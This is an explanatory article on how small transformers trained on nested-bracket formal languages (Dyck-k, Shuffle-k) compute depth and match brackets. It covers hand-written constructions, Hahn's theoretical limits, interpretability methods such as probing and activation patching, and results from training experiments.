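# How transformers trained on formal languages track nested brackets and context-free structure

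## Bracket languages, grammars and how a mechanism is tested

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. A formal language is a set of strings over a given alphabet, defined by exact rules. Researchers train small transformers on formal languages to learn how they handle nesting, where one phrase sits inside another. In "the keys that the man holds are old", the pair "man … holds" sits inside the pair "keys … are". Balanced brackets isolate this pattern. The research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

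Artificial languages are useful for studying networks because their correct structure is known. Linguists disagree about the structure of many English sentences, and nobody can confidently list the intermediate quantities a reader must work out. For a bracket string, a few lines of code can compute the nesting depth at every position and the bracket that must close next. A researcher can then check whether the network's internal vectors encode those quantities, which is why Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) chose brackets for their experiments in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. But the grammar determines only the string's structure, and different procedures can compute it correctly, so the textbook procedure is only a hypothesis about what a trained network does.

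### Depth and the stack

Dyck-k is the language of all correctly nested strings over k types of brackets. For example, "[ ]" belongs to Dyck-2, but "[ ( ] )" does not. The running example is "( [ ] { [ ]", an unfinished Dyck-3 string that can be completed by adding "} )".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | { | [ | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
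| Stack, top at the right | ( | ( [ | ( | ( { | ( { [ | ( { |

The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to and including that position. The stack is a list that grows and shrinks only at one end, called the top. Each opening bracket is added to the top, and each closing bracket removes the top item, which must be of the same type. The top item is the last open bracket, meaning the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. After six symbols, the last open bracket is "{", so "}" is the only closing bracket that may come next, even though "(" is also open.

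Depth can also be used to find the same bracket. Openings and closings alternate within each level of nesting, so the third closing at a level belongs to the third opening at that level. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses this fact to build a procedure for checking bracket strings. The alternation also means that the last open bracket is the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In the example, the current depth is 2, and the latest opening bracket with depth 2 is the "{" at position 4. A transformer has no built-in stack, but it can look back at any earlier position, so it can find the right bracket this way if it has the depth of every position.

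With a single bracket type, depth is all there is to know. A counter that adds one for "(" and subtracts one for ")" decides the matter: it must never fall below zero and must end at zero. With two types this fails. "( [" and "[ (" contain the same brackets and have the same depth, yet "]" must close the first and ")" the second. A separate counter for each type does not help, because it would let "( [ ) ]" through. (That string is legal in Shuffle-2, where the two types may interleave freely. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, note that k counters are enough for Shuffle-k.)

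Merrill (2021) explains in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* that a machine with a fixed number of counters can reach only polynomially many memory states as the string grows, while tracking two or more bracket types requires exponentially many. Twenty opening brackets of two types can appear in 2^20 orders, over a million, and each order requires a different sequence of closing brackets. Two counters, one for each type, can separate these orders into only 21 groups.

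Most experiments limit the nesting depth. Dyck-(k,D) contains the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D, so the running example can begin a string of Dyck-(3,3) but not one of Dyck-(3,2). Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, argue that the limit is realistic because clauses in natural language rarely nest more than three deep. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) suggests that limited human memory is the cause. The limit also makes the number of possible stacks finite. Dyck-(3,3) has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible stacks, few enough to store in a lookup table. Dyck-(20,10), on which Sharma and colleagues trained their basic models, has more than ten trillion, so a small network that does well on it cannot have memorised them one by one.

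### Grammars and parse trees

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each rewrite one symbol as a sequence of symbols, whatever stands to its left and right. Four rules generate Dyck-3:

- X → ( X ) X
- X → [ X ] X
- X → { X } X
- X → nothing

X is a nonterminal, a symbol that stands for a phrase and does not appear in the finished string. The derivation of "( [ ] { [ ] } )" starts with X. The round-bracket rule replaces it with "( X ) X", and deleting the final X leaves "( X )". The square-bracket rule then gives "( [ X ] X )", and deleting the X between the square brackets leaves "( [ ] X )". The curly-bracket rule replaces the remaining X with "{ X } X". Applying the square-bracket rule inside the curly brackets and deleting every remaining X completes the string. A diagram that joins each X to the symbols that replaced it is the string's parse tree. Two brackets that come from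 the same rule application are partners.

These four rules give each string exactly one parse tree. Merrill's grammar instead has a rule X → X X that puts two balanced strings side by side. This makes the grammar ambiguous, meaning that one string can have several trees. In "( ) ( ) ( )", for example, either the first two pairs or the last two can form a group. The ambiguity is harmless here because every tree pairs the same brackets, but in other grammars the choice of tree changes which phrases the string contains. A machine with one stack that cannot guess handles only some context-free languages, so general parsers use dynamic programming, storing the answers for short stretches of the string and combining them for longer ones.

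Brackets are especially important among these languages because of a theorem by Chomsky and Schützenberger. It states that any context-free language can be produced from some Dyck-k by keeping only the strings that a finite-state machine accepts, then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. Yao and colleagues conclude that Dyck-k contains the essence of all context-free languages. However, the theorem is about sets of strings, so it does not guarantee that a network that has learned brackets uses the same method on another grammar.

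### The parts of a transformer

The embedding turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. The vector for "[" is the same at positions 2 and 5, so the network also needs position information. The usual method adds a second vector that depends on the position and may consist of learned numbers or of sine and cosine values. Yao and colleagues instead use a single number, the position divided by the length of the string.

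Attention moves information between positions. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out the calculation. From the vector at each position i, three learned matrices produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ divided by √d, where d is the length of the keys. The softmax function then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one:

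αᵢⱼ = exp(scoreᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(scoreᵢₘ)

The result at position i is the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ. This is a plain average of the values if all scores are equal, and nearly a copy of one value if its score far exceeds the rest. The table of weights αᵢⱼ is called the attention pattern. An attention head is one unit that performs this computation, and a layer may have several. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so position i receives nothing from the symbols to its right.

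A feed-forward network follows the attention in each layer. It processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplying by another matrix. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector at that position. This running sum is the residual stream, and after any layer it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's components from each component and rescales the result to a standard length. This preserves the result's direction but discards its original length, which affects how a network can represent a count.

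The number of layers matters even when nesting is shallow. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* proves that to recognise Dyck-(2,2), a one-layer transformer needs a width that grows in proportion to the length of the string.

### Three training tasks

In next-symbol prediction, the network has a causal mask and gives a probability for every possible next symbol at each position. In the distribution used in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the next symbol is an opening bracket with probability q, spread evenly over the k types, and otherwise the one correct closing bracket. At depth 0 the next bracket must be an opening one, and at the maximum depth D it must be a closing one. With q = 1/2, k = 3 and D = 3, the correct probabilities after "( [ ] { [ ]" are 1/2 for "}", 1/6 for each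 opening bracket and zero for ")" and "]". Since no model can predict the random choices, researchers usually score whether the model predicts the right type of closing bracket. Sharma and colleagues count only closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners, where the neighbouring symbols help little.

In masked-symbol prediction, the network fills in a hidden symbol from the context on both sides. If the fourth symbol of "( [ ] { [ ] } )" is hidden, the later "}" shows that it must be "{". The task needs no causal mask, and information flowing from right to left helps the network solve it.

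In classification, the network reads a whole string and labels it balanced or unbalanced. A common method reduces the vector at the last position, or at a special symbol added to the string, to a single number and accepts the string if that number is positive. The training signal is one bit per string, so the network can fit the training data with any shortcut that separates the balanced examples from the unbalanced ones.

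### Four kinds of evidence

An attention pattern is the easiest thing to look at. If position 6 of the running example places nearly all its weight on position 4, the last open bracket, the head has stack-like attention there. The pattern shows where the head reads from, but not how much that information affects the output. A large weight on a value vector has no effect if later layers don't use that vector, and many small weights can together determine the output. Barez and colleagues cite findings that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

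A probe tests what a network's internal vectors contain. The researcher freezes the trained network, collects its vectors for many strings, and trains a small separate model, often just a linear function, to recover a property such as depth from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several baselines for judging the probe's score, including a probe on a network with random weights, which can do surprisingly well, and a probe trained on randomly assigned labels. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 on random ones, most of its success may come from memorising labels. Simple probes are less prone to this than complex ones.

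Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a network's activations contain some information. The network may not use it, and the residual stream makes this likely. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so what an early layer wrote stays there after it has served its purpose, unless a later layer cancels it. A probe may also be able to read a property because the property correlates with something else the network needs. Belinkov describes experiments in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it.

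Sharma and colleagues encountered this problem in four two-layer models trained on harder bracket languages, from Dyck-(20,18) to Dyck-(40,18). A linear probe accounted for 71 to 89 per cent of the variance in depth, but removing the direction it found left accuracy on distant pairs unchanged. This is good evidence that the final prediction does not need depth in that form at the output of the second layer, where the probe read it. It is weaker evidence that depth plays no part at all, because attention had already fetched the matching bracket by then, and the same researchers found signs that directions picked out by their probes help steer that attention.

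Removing a direction is one form of ablation. For a direction w, the operation replaces a vector h by h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w, which leaves the part of h perpendicular to w unchanged. Other forms set the output of an attention head to zero or to its average. Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another by setting the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. A large loss of accuracy shows that the network depended on the missing part for those inputs, provided that removing a random part of the same size lowers accuracy less. This comparison is needed because any crude change can push a network into states that don't occur in normal use.

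A null result is harder to interpret, because another part of the model may carry the same information or take over the function. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads in language models that become active when the usual head is missing, and cites a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

Activation patching swaps information instead of deleting it. For example, the clean input could be "( [ ] { [ ]" and the corrupted input "( [ ] ( [ ]". The nesting depth is the same at every position, but the required closing bracket changes from "}" to ")". The researcher runs the network on the clean input and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the corrupted input and overwrites one vector with the saved one. If the output switches to "}", that vector was sufficient to restore the clean behaviour.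 Copying a vector from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the vector was necessary.

Restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. If the output needs two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour, while corrupting only one has no effect. Patching also traces only what differs between the two inputs. This pair can locate the type of the last open bracket, but finding the components that track depth would require a pair of strings that differ in depth.

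The result also depends on where the patch is made. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket in this way and patched the vector at the position where the network predicts the closing bracket. Patching before the second layer's attention step recovered essentially none of the correct behaviour, and patching after that step recovered all of it. They point out that the full recovery was guaranteed, because in a two-layer network everything after that step depends only on the restored vector. The failure of the earlier patch is more informative, because it shows that the bracket's type reaches this position through the second layer's attention.

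## A hand-written two-layer solution for bounded nesting

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size cannot fully handle Dyck-2, a language of nested brackets, once the strings are long enough. In 2021, Yao and colleagues gave a construction, meaning a set of weights chosen by hand, that solves the problem when nesting has a maximum depth. The two-layer version has since become a common hypothesis about what trained networks do, and *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) uses it to guide a study of networks trained on brackets.

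### Hahn's limit

Hahn's first result concerns hard attention, in which a head copies only the vector from the highest-scoring position. For any hard-attention transformer, one can fix a small share of the input symbols, say 10 per cent, so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the length of the string. The theorem holds for weights of any size and unlimited numerical precision.

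A hard-attention head attends only to the highest score, so the proof uses a few well-placed symbols with high scores to draw attention away from nearly everything else. Each vector in the first layer then depends on a limited number of symbols. The same method works on the next layer, and because the number of layers is fixed, the final output also depends on a limited number of symbols.

To apply this to Dyck-1, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")". In a string of 1,000 symbols, that is 200 at each end. The theorem then fixes up to 100 more. Even if all of those are closing brackets, the 200 opening brackets keep the depth above zero, so the roughly 500 free symbols can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. In a long enough string, the output does not depend on most of them. Changing one of these from "(" to ")" in a balanced string makes it unbalanced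 but leaves the output unchanged, so the network must get one of the two strings wrong.

This proof needs deep nesting. Its strings begin with 200 opening brackets, but four in a row are enough to exclude a string from Dyck-(1,3). Hahn points out that the method fails for languages in which a few symbols can force rejection. For example, a hard-attention head can recognise strings made only of ones by searching for a zero. With a depth limit, a short run of opening brackets can also force rejection, so Hahn's proof no longer rules out hard attention. Showing that a transformer can do the task still requires a construction.

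Ordinary softmax attention, also called soft attention, needs a different argument. If the weights are fixed, the attention scores stay within a fixed range, so in a string of length n no position can receive more than C/n of the attention, for some constant C. Hahn shows that changing one symbol, other than the last, therefore changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The prefixes "( [ ] { [ ]" and "( [ ] ( [ ]" differ in one symbol but require different closing brackets. In long strings that differ in the same way, the network's two final vectors become almost identical, and so do its predictions. Its loss on the type of the closing bracket approaches that of guessing between the two types at random.

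This limits how confident the network can be, but a very small difference between two vectors may still give the correct bracket the higher probability. Hahn explains that proving a similar limit on accuracy would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory. The result also concerns arbitrarily long strings. For any maximum length, some transformer is perfect on all shorter strings, but its weights or its number of heads and layers must grow with that maximum.

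The soft-attention argument applies equally to shallow strings, so limiting depth does not avoid it. Yao and colleagues instead rely on layer normalisation, which can magnify a small difference by a factor of up to n and so violates Hahn's assumption that every step is smooth.

### The first layer computes depth

In Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction, the vector at each position starts with a binary code for the bracket type, a bit that is 1 for opening brackets and 0 for closing ones, and the position i/n. It also has two empty components that will hold the depth.

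At position i, the first attention head gives equal scores to all positions up to and including i, so each receives a weight of 1/i. The values are +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Their sum is the depth dᵢ, and attention returns their average, dᵢ/i. The table shows the result for the running example, along with two numbers that the feed-forward network uses for a maximum depth of D = 3.

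| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | { | [ | ] |
| Depth d | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Attention output d/i | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| Direction (5 − d, d) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |

To recover the depth d, the network must know the position i as well as the ratio d/i. Positions 3 and 6 both have a ratio of 1/3, but their depths are 1 and 2. Positions 2, 4 and 6 all have depth 2, but their ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

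For a single bracket type, the ratio is enough. Yang and colleagues give a two-layer construction for Dyck-1 that applies the counter's test directly to the ratio, which works because dividing by i never changes a number's sign and leaves zero at zero. With several bracket types, the network needs the depth itself because it has to find an earlier position with exactly the same depth.

Yao and colleagues represent each depth as a direction in the plane, because even the exact depth would be a poor search key if stored as a single number. Attention compares keys and queries by multiplying them, so a query of 2 would score 4 against a key of 2 but 6 against a key of 3, and the head would attend more to the deeper bracket.

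The feed-forward network builds this direction from d/i and 1/i. The second number can come from an extra attention head or an extra position input. Multiplying 1/i by D + 2 and subtracting d/i gives (D + 2 − d)/i, so the network can form the pair

((D + 2 − d)/i, d/i).

At position 3, the pair is (4/3, 1/3), which points in the same direction as (4, 1). At position 6, it is (1/2, 1/3), which points in the same direction as (3, 2). The division by i affects only the pair's length, and layer normalisation discards length. Layer normalisation also subtracts the average, so the network adds the negative of each number to make the average zero beforehand. Replacing negative numbers with zero then removes these extra components. After rescaling, the depth vector is

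**d** = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)).

For D = 3, depths 1, 2 and 3 correspond to angles of about 14, 34 and 56 degrees. Positions 2, 4 and 6 now have the same depth vector, and position 3 has a different one.

### The second layer finds the last open bracket

The second attention layer searches for the latest opening bracket with the current depth. Position i gives each position j up to i the score

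20D² (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) + j/n + 2oⱼ,

where oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term rewards equal depth, the second favours later positions, and the third favours opening brackets. For position 6 of the running example, with D = 3 and n = 8, the scores are:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | { | [ | ] |
| Depth term | 169.5 | 180 | 169.5 | 180 | 166.2 | 180 |
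| Position term | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Opening-bracket term | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 171.6 | 182.25 | 169.9 | 182.5 | 168.8 | 180.75 |

Positions 1, 3 and 5 score lower because they have the wrong depth. Position 6 has the right depth but scores lower because it holds a closing bracket. That leaves the "[" at position 2, which the bracket at position 3 has already closed, and the "{" at position 4, which is still open. The "{" scores 0.25 higher because it comes later.

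The large factor 20D² is necessary because the depth vectors point in similar directions. The dot product of two different depth vectors is less than 1 − 1/(10D²), so a wrong depth lowers the score by more than 2 points. The position term can add at most 1, so a nearby bracket at the wrong depth always scores lower than the correct one. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes the same algorithm with perpendicular depth vectors, whose dot products are zero. These are easier to tell apart but need a separate dimension for every depth, whereas Yao and colleagues' encoding always uses two numbers.

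Yao and colleagues call this a soft-attention network, but its second layer uses a hard-attention head. With these scores, a softmax would put only about 51 per cent of the weight on "{" and 40 per cent on the "[" at position 2. Multiplying all the scores by 40 would raise the share of "{" above 99.99 per cent. The position term differs by only 1/n between neighbouring positions, so a softmax version needs a larger multiplier, and therefore larger weights, for longer strings. Hahn's argument does not rule this out, because it concerns fixed weights.

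The head copies the vector of "{" to position 6. The final feed-forward network reads the bracket type from it and permits "}". It also permits any opening bracket, because the current depth of 2 is below the maximum of 3. When no bracket is open, the head selects a special start marker in front of the string, and the network permits the string to end. (The tables omit this marker, which shifts the positions and depths by one but does not alter the procedure.)

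Yao and colleagues count this as generating the language because every permitted symbol receives at least a minimum probability and every forbidden symbol receives less than that minimum. Their definition does not require the probabilities to be correct.

To classify whole strings, the construction adds a third layer. For each closing bracket, the network finds the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the depth just before the closing bracket. In the running example, the depth just before the "]" at position 3 is 2, so the network finds the "[" at position 2. It then compares the types of the two brackets, and the third layer checks for an error at any position.

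### Cancelling pairs round by round

Yao and colleagues also give a construction that removes matched bracket pairs from the inside out without computing depth. Each layer performs one round of removal.

Each position stores two bits, one for whether its bracket has been matched and one for whether there is an error. In each layer, one hard-attention head finds the nearest unmatched bracket to the left and another finds the nearest unmatched bracket to the right. The left-hand head scores position j as j/n − mⱼ, where mⱼ is 1 if the bracket is matched and 0 otherwise. The first term favors later positions, and the second puts every matched bracket below all unmatched ones.

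The feed-forward network then compares each opening bracket with the nearest unmatched bracket on its right, and each closing bracket with the nearest unmatched bracket on its left. If the two face each other and have the same type, both count as matched. If they face each other but have different types, the network records an error. If they face the same way, nothing changes in that round. After D rounds, a final layer checks for any error or unmatched bracket.

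Yang and colleagues include a version for Dyck-(1,2) in their cookbook. With one bracket type, no mismatch of types is possible, so each position needs only an active bit that starts at 1 and becomes 0 when the bracket finds its partner. The first round compares immediate neighbours, and the second compares the nearest brackets that are still active. On the string "( )", it works as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
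|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
| Active at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active after round one | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Active after round two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round one, positions 2 and 3 cancel, and so do positions 4 and 5. The opening bracket at position 1 has another opening bracket beside it, so it stays active. In round two, the nearest active bracket to its right is the closing bracket at position 6, and the outer pair cancels. All the bits are now 0, so the network accepts the string. On "( ( ( ) ) )", round one removes the innermost pair and round two removes the middle pair. The outer pair stays active, and the network correctly rejects the string because its depth is 3.

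*An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) applies formal verification to this hand-written version. It describes the embedding, attention and feed-forward parts as separate processes, connects them with equations, and derives the whole network's behaviour from those equations. Applying the same method to a trained network would first require an equally exact description of that network's parts.

The depth-based and cancelling constructions can solve the same language with different intermediate computations. The first layer of the depth-based construction computes the depth of every position, while an intermediate layer of the cancelling construction records which pairs have already closed. The cancelling heads also read in both directions, which suits a classifier that sees the whole string. Yao and colleagues can adapt the cancelling construction to next-symbol prediction by adding a marker at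 the end of the available prefix, where the network produces its answer.

### Replacing position encodings with a start marker

The depth-based construction uses position information twice, first to turn d/i into a depth and then to prefer the later of two brackets with the same depth. Hayakawa and Sato show that a transformer can recover this information without any position encoding, using only a causal mask and a start marker.

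A head can use the marker to encode position by attending evenly to every symbol so far, with a value of 1 at the marker and 0 at every bracket. After i brackets, it returns 1/(i + 1), because the marker is one of i + 1 symbols. At positions 3 and 6 of the running example, this gives 1/4 and 1/7. A second average, with values of +1 for opening brackets, −1 for closing brackets and 0 for the marker, gives 1/4 and 2/7. Dividing the second average by the first gives the depths, 1 and 2.

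Hayakawa and Sato's network for next-symbol prediction has three layers. The first produces a position code, the second computes depth, and the third fetches the matching opening bracket, or the start marker if no bracket is open. Their classifier has five layers. It computes the depth and the depth plus one, because the depth after a closing bracket is one lower than the depth at the matching opening bracket. The fourth layer matches the brackets, and the fifth checks that every match was correct and that the final depth is zero. Both networks work on Dyck-k without a depth limit.

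These networks also meet Hayakawa and Sato's standard for prediction, which is stricter than Yao and colleagues' definition. It requires the output to approximate the true next-symbol probabilities as closely as desired.

Without the start marker, a causal transformer that has no position information cannot distinguish the first two positions of a string that begins "( (". The first position attends to one "(" and the second to two identical ones. The average of two identical vectors is the same vector, so the transformer computes the same output at both positions, although their depths are 1 and 2. Hayakawa and Sato therefore require the first two symbols to differ. Under this condition and a mild one on the embeddings, they prove that a seven-layer network can predict the next symbols. A nine-layer network can classify strings correctly with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

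### Size and precision

The main constructions compare as follows. A width of "order log k" grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of bracket types.

| Construction | Language | Task | Layers | Width | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth lookup | Dyck-(k,D) | Next symbol | 2 | order log k | order log n bits |
| Depth lookup with error check | Dyck-(k,D) | Classification | 3 | order log k | order log n bits |
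| Cancelling pairs | Dyck-(k,D) | Classification | D + 1 | order log k | order log n bits |
| Start marker | Dyck-k | Next symbol | 3 | order log k | unlimited |
| Start marker | Dyck-k | Classification | 5 | order log k | unlimited |

The width can be small because each position retrieves only the bracket it needs from the string, so no single vector has to hold the whole stack. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a single memory forward, so that memory has to hold the stack. For Dyck-(128,15), a full stack of 15 brackets takes 15 × 7 = 105 bits, while the type of one bracket takes 7. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that a recurrent network with fixed precision needs memory proportional to D log k.

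The width of order log k also depends on having only one legal closing bracket at a time. In Shuffle-k, several may be legal at once, and a next-symbol predictor must represent all of them. Hayakawa and Sato prove that the predictor's width must grow at least as fast as k/log k. They also compare their Dyck construction with a two-layer one by Wen and colleagues, which uses no position encoding but has a width of order k²D². For 20 bracket types and a depth of 10, k²D² is 40,000.

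Precision is the number of bits used for each stored value. Ten bits can distinguish about a thousand positions, and twenty about a million. Yao and colleagues prove that no hard-attention network can recognise even Dyck-(k,2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n, where n is the string length, so their constructions use close to the minimum precision. The required precision grows slowly, but a network with a fixed number of bits still cannot handle strings of every length.

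Removing the depth limit requires much greater numerical precision. Yao and colleagues extend their two-layer construction to Dyck-k by replacing the depth limit D with the string length n in the depth vectors. The dot product of the vectors for neighbouring depths can then differ from 1 by only about 1/n². The network also needs n as an input and a further position value, i/n³. They warn that training may not find this version in practice. Hayakawa and Sato avoid rounding by assuming infinitely precise real numbers, which they acknowledge as a limitation because practical models often use 16 bits or fewer.

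### Existence and training

A construction proves that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the prediction error, and the proof does not show that these steps lead to the constructed weights. Yao and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments to see whether transformers could learn the task.

They trained networks on strings from Dyck-(8,10) with up to 700 symbols. Networks with two or more layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on new strings of the same lengths, whether they encoded position with learned vectors, sine and cosine vectors, or a single number proportional to the position. On strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, only the networks using the single number stayed nearly perfect. They then tested two-layer networks of this kind on 16 languages with up to 128 bracket types and a depth of up to 15. Accuracy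 was above 99.9 per cent at the training lengths and above 94 per cent on longer strings. Recurrent networks of similar width fell below 80 per cent on the three languages with the largest combinations of types and depth.

Hayakawa and Sato found a similar pattern on Dyck-8. Networks with position encodings did better at the training lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply on strings up to a fifth longer. Networks without position encodings lost only a little accuracy on the longer strings.

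These results show that training can find a good solution, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone which one it found. Failure on longer strings is also only weak evidence that a network has not learned the construction. A network could carry out the depth lookup perfectly up to position 700 and still fail at position 701, because training never adjusted the vector for that position.

If a trained network uses this construction, its first attention layer should produce the depth divided by the position, its first feed-forward network should turn this into a vector that depends only on depth, and its second attention layer should select the last open bracket. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) reports trained two-layer networks with this second-layer attention, but Wen and colleagues found accurate networks whose attention patterns look quite different.

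## Counting open brackets: one bracket type and interleaved types

In the hand-written solution, the first layer computes depth and the second uses it to find the last open bracket. Some languages require only the first step, counting. Dyck-1 is the simplest, and Shuffle-k extends it to k bracket types that may overlap freely. Researchers can use these languages to look for a counting mechanism in trained networks that don't also have to search for a bracket.

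### One counter for each type

A Shuffle-2 string merges a balanced string of round brackets with a balanced string of square brackets, keeping the symbols of each in their original order. The strings "( )" and "[ ]" merge in six ways. Four of these, "( ) [ ]", "[ ] ( )", "( [ ] )" and "[ ( ) ]", also belong to Dyck-2. The other two, "( [ ) ]" and "[ ( ] )", do not, because their pairs cross.

Two counters, one for each type, are enough to process any Shuffle-2 string. The table follows them through "( [ ( ] ) )".

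| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | [ | ( | ] | ) | ) |
| Open round brackets | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Open square brackets | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closing brackets allowed next | ) | ) or ] | ) or ] | ) | ) | none |

The string is valid because neither counter falls below zero and both end at zero. An opening bracket is always allowed, a closing bracket is allowed when its own counter is above zero, and the string may end when every counter is at zero. The legal next symbols therefore depend only on whether each bracket type has any brackets open, so a network that predicts them doesn't need the exact counts.

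In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) prove that one transformer layer can run all k counters at once. The later experiments build on this work. Every key in their construction is zero, so each position attends equally to itself and all earlier symbols. Each counter uses two components of the value vectors. For the round-bracket counter, these are (+1, −1) at "(", (−1, +1) at ")" and (0, 0) at every other bracket. If c round brackets are open at position i, attention returns (c/i, −c/i), which is the same ratio of depth to position as in the hand-written solution for bounded nesting.

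The feed-forward network then replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive count makes only the first component nonzero, a negative count makes only the second nonzero, and a count of zero makes both zero. Dividing by i doesn't change the sign of the count, so the network can answer the yes-or-no question without recovering the count itself. For example, in the Shuffle-3 prefix "( [ ] { [ ]", the ratios at position 6 are 1/6 for round brackets, 0 for square and 1/6 for curly, so either ")" or "}" may come next, whereas in Dyck-3 the only closing bracket allowed would be "}".

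### What training found

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on 10,000 valid strings each from Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. Most of the networks had one or two layers and vectors of 3 to 32 numbers. At every position the network had to predict the full set of legal next symbols, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

The researchers compared three ways of handling position: adding a vector for each absolute position, encoding the distance between positions, and using only the causal mask. They also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. All the networks scored 100 per cent on strings of the same lengths as in training. The next table gives the percentage of strings each network handled correctly in the longest test group. For Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2, the training strings had at most 50 symbols and the strings in this group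 had 102 to 150. For the other two languages, the group included strings of up to 200 symbols.

| Language | Causal mask only | Absolute positions | Relative positions | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 100 | 60.7 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 93.0 | 63.3 | 3.8 | 100 |
| Shuffle-4 | 98.8 | 20.8 | 5.5 | 99.6 |
| Shuffle-6 | 94.0 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 99.5 |

The networks with only a causal mask did far better than the other transformers on all three Shuffle languages. This fits the construction, in which an equal average over the prefix works at any length without position vectors. The small losses in accuracy are also unsurprising, because a single open bracket gives a ratio of 1/50 at position 50 and 1/150 at position 150, so the network must distinguish smaller values from zero as the input gets longer.

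The scoring rule makes the failures look worse than they are. If errors fell independently on strings of 125 symbols, a whole-string score of 63.3 per cent would mean that about 99.6 per cent of positions were correct, and even a score of 3.8 per cent would mean about 97 per cent. The selection of models makes the results look better. Each score is the mean of the best five results from a search over about 162 combinations of settings, so it is a poor guide to how well training usually works.

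The same pattern held for counting tasks without brackets. One was to recognise strings made of a block of a's, then equally long blocks of b's and c's. Networks with only a causal mask scored 100 per cent on the longest strings, compared with 5.3 per cent for networks with absolute position encodings. Another task was to recognise complete logical expressions in which each operator comes before its arguments. In "+ 1 0", the number of values still missing starts at 1, rises to 2 after the operator, and falls to 1 and then 0 as the values arrive. A running sum solves this task the same way it solves Dyck-1.

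Bhattamishra and colleagues then examined some of the trained networks and found that attention was nearly uniform and that the value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs. Components of the attention output correlated with the ratio of depth to length for each bracket type, with a coefficient of about 0.99. In a network trained on Shuffle-4, four components each followed the ratio for a different bracket type.

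This is better evidence than an attention pattern normally provides. Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so nearly equal weights and opposite values must produce something close to the ratio, which explains where the number comes from. However, both observations come from a handful of very small networks, and the researchers did not alter the weights or vectors to check that the output depends on them.

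### Where plain counting stops working

An equal average ignores order. More generally, a one-layer network whose only positional information comes from a causal mask cannot distinguish two strings that contain the same number of each symbol and end in the same symbol. This holds for any attention weights, because the score the network gives each earlier symbol does not depend on that symbol's position. The limitation is harmless for Shuffle-k, since the bracket counts do not depend on order.

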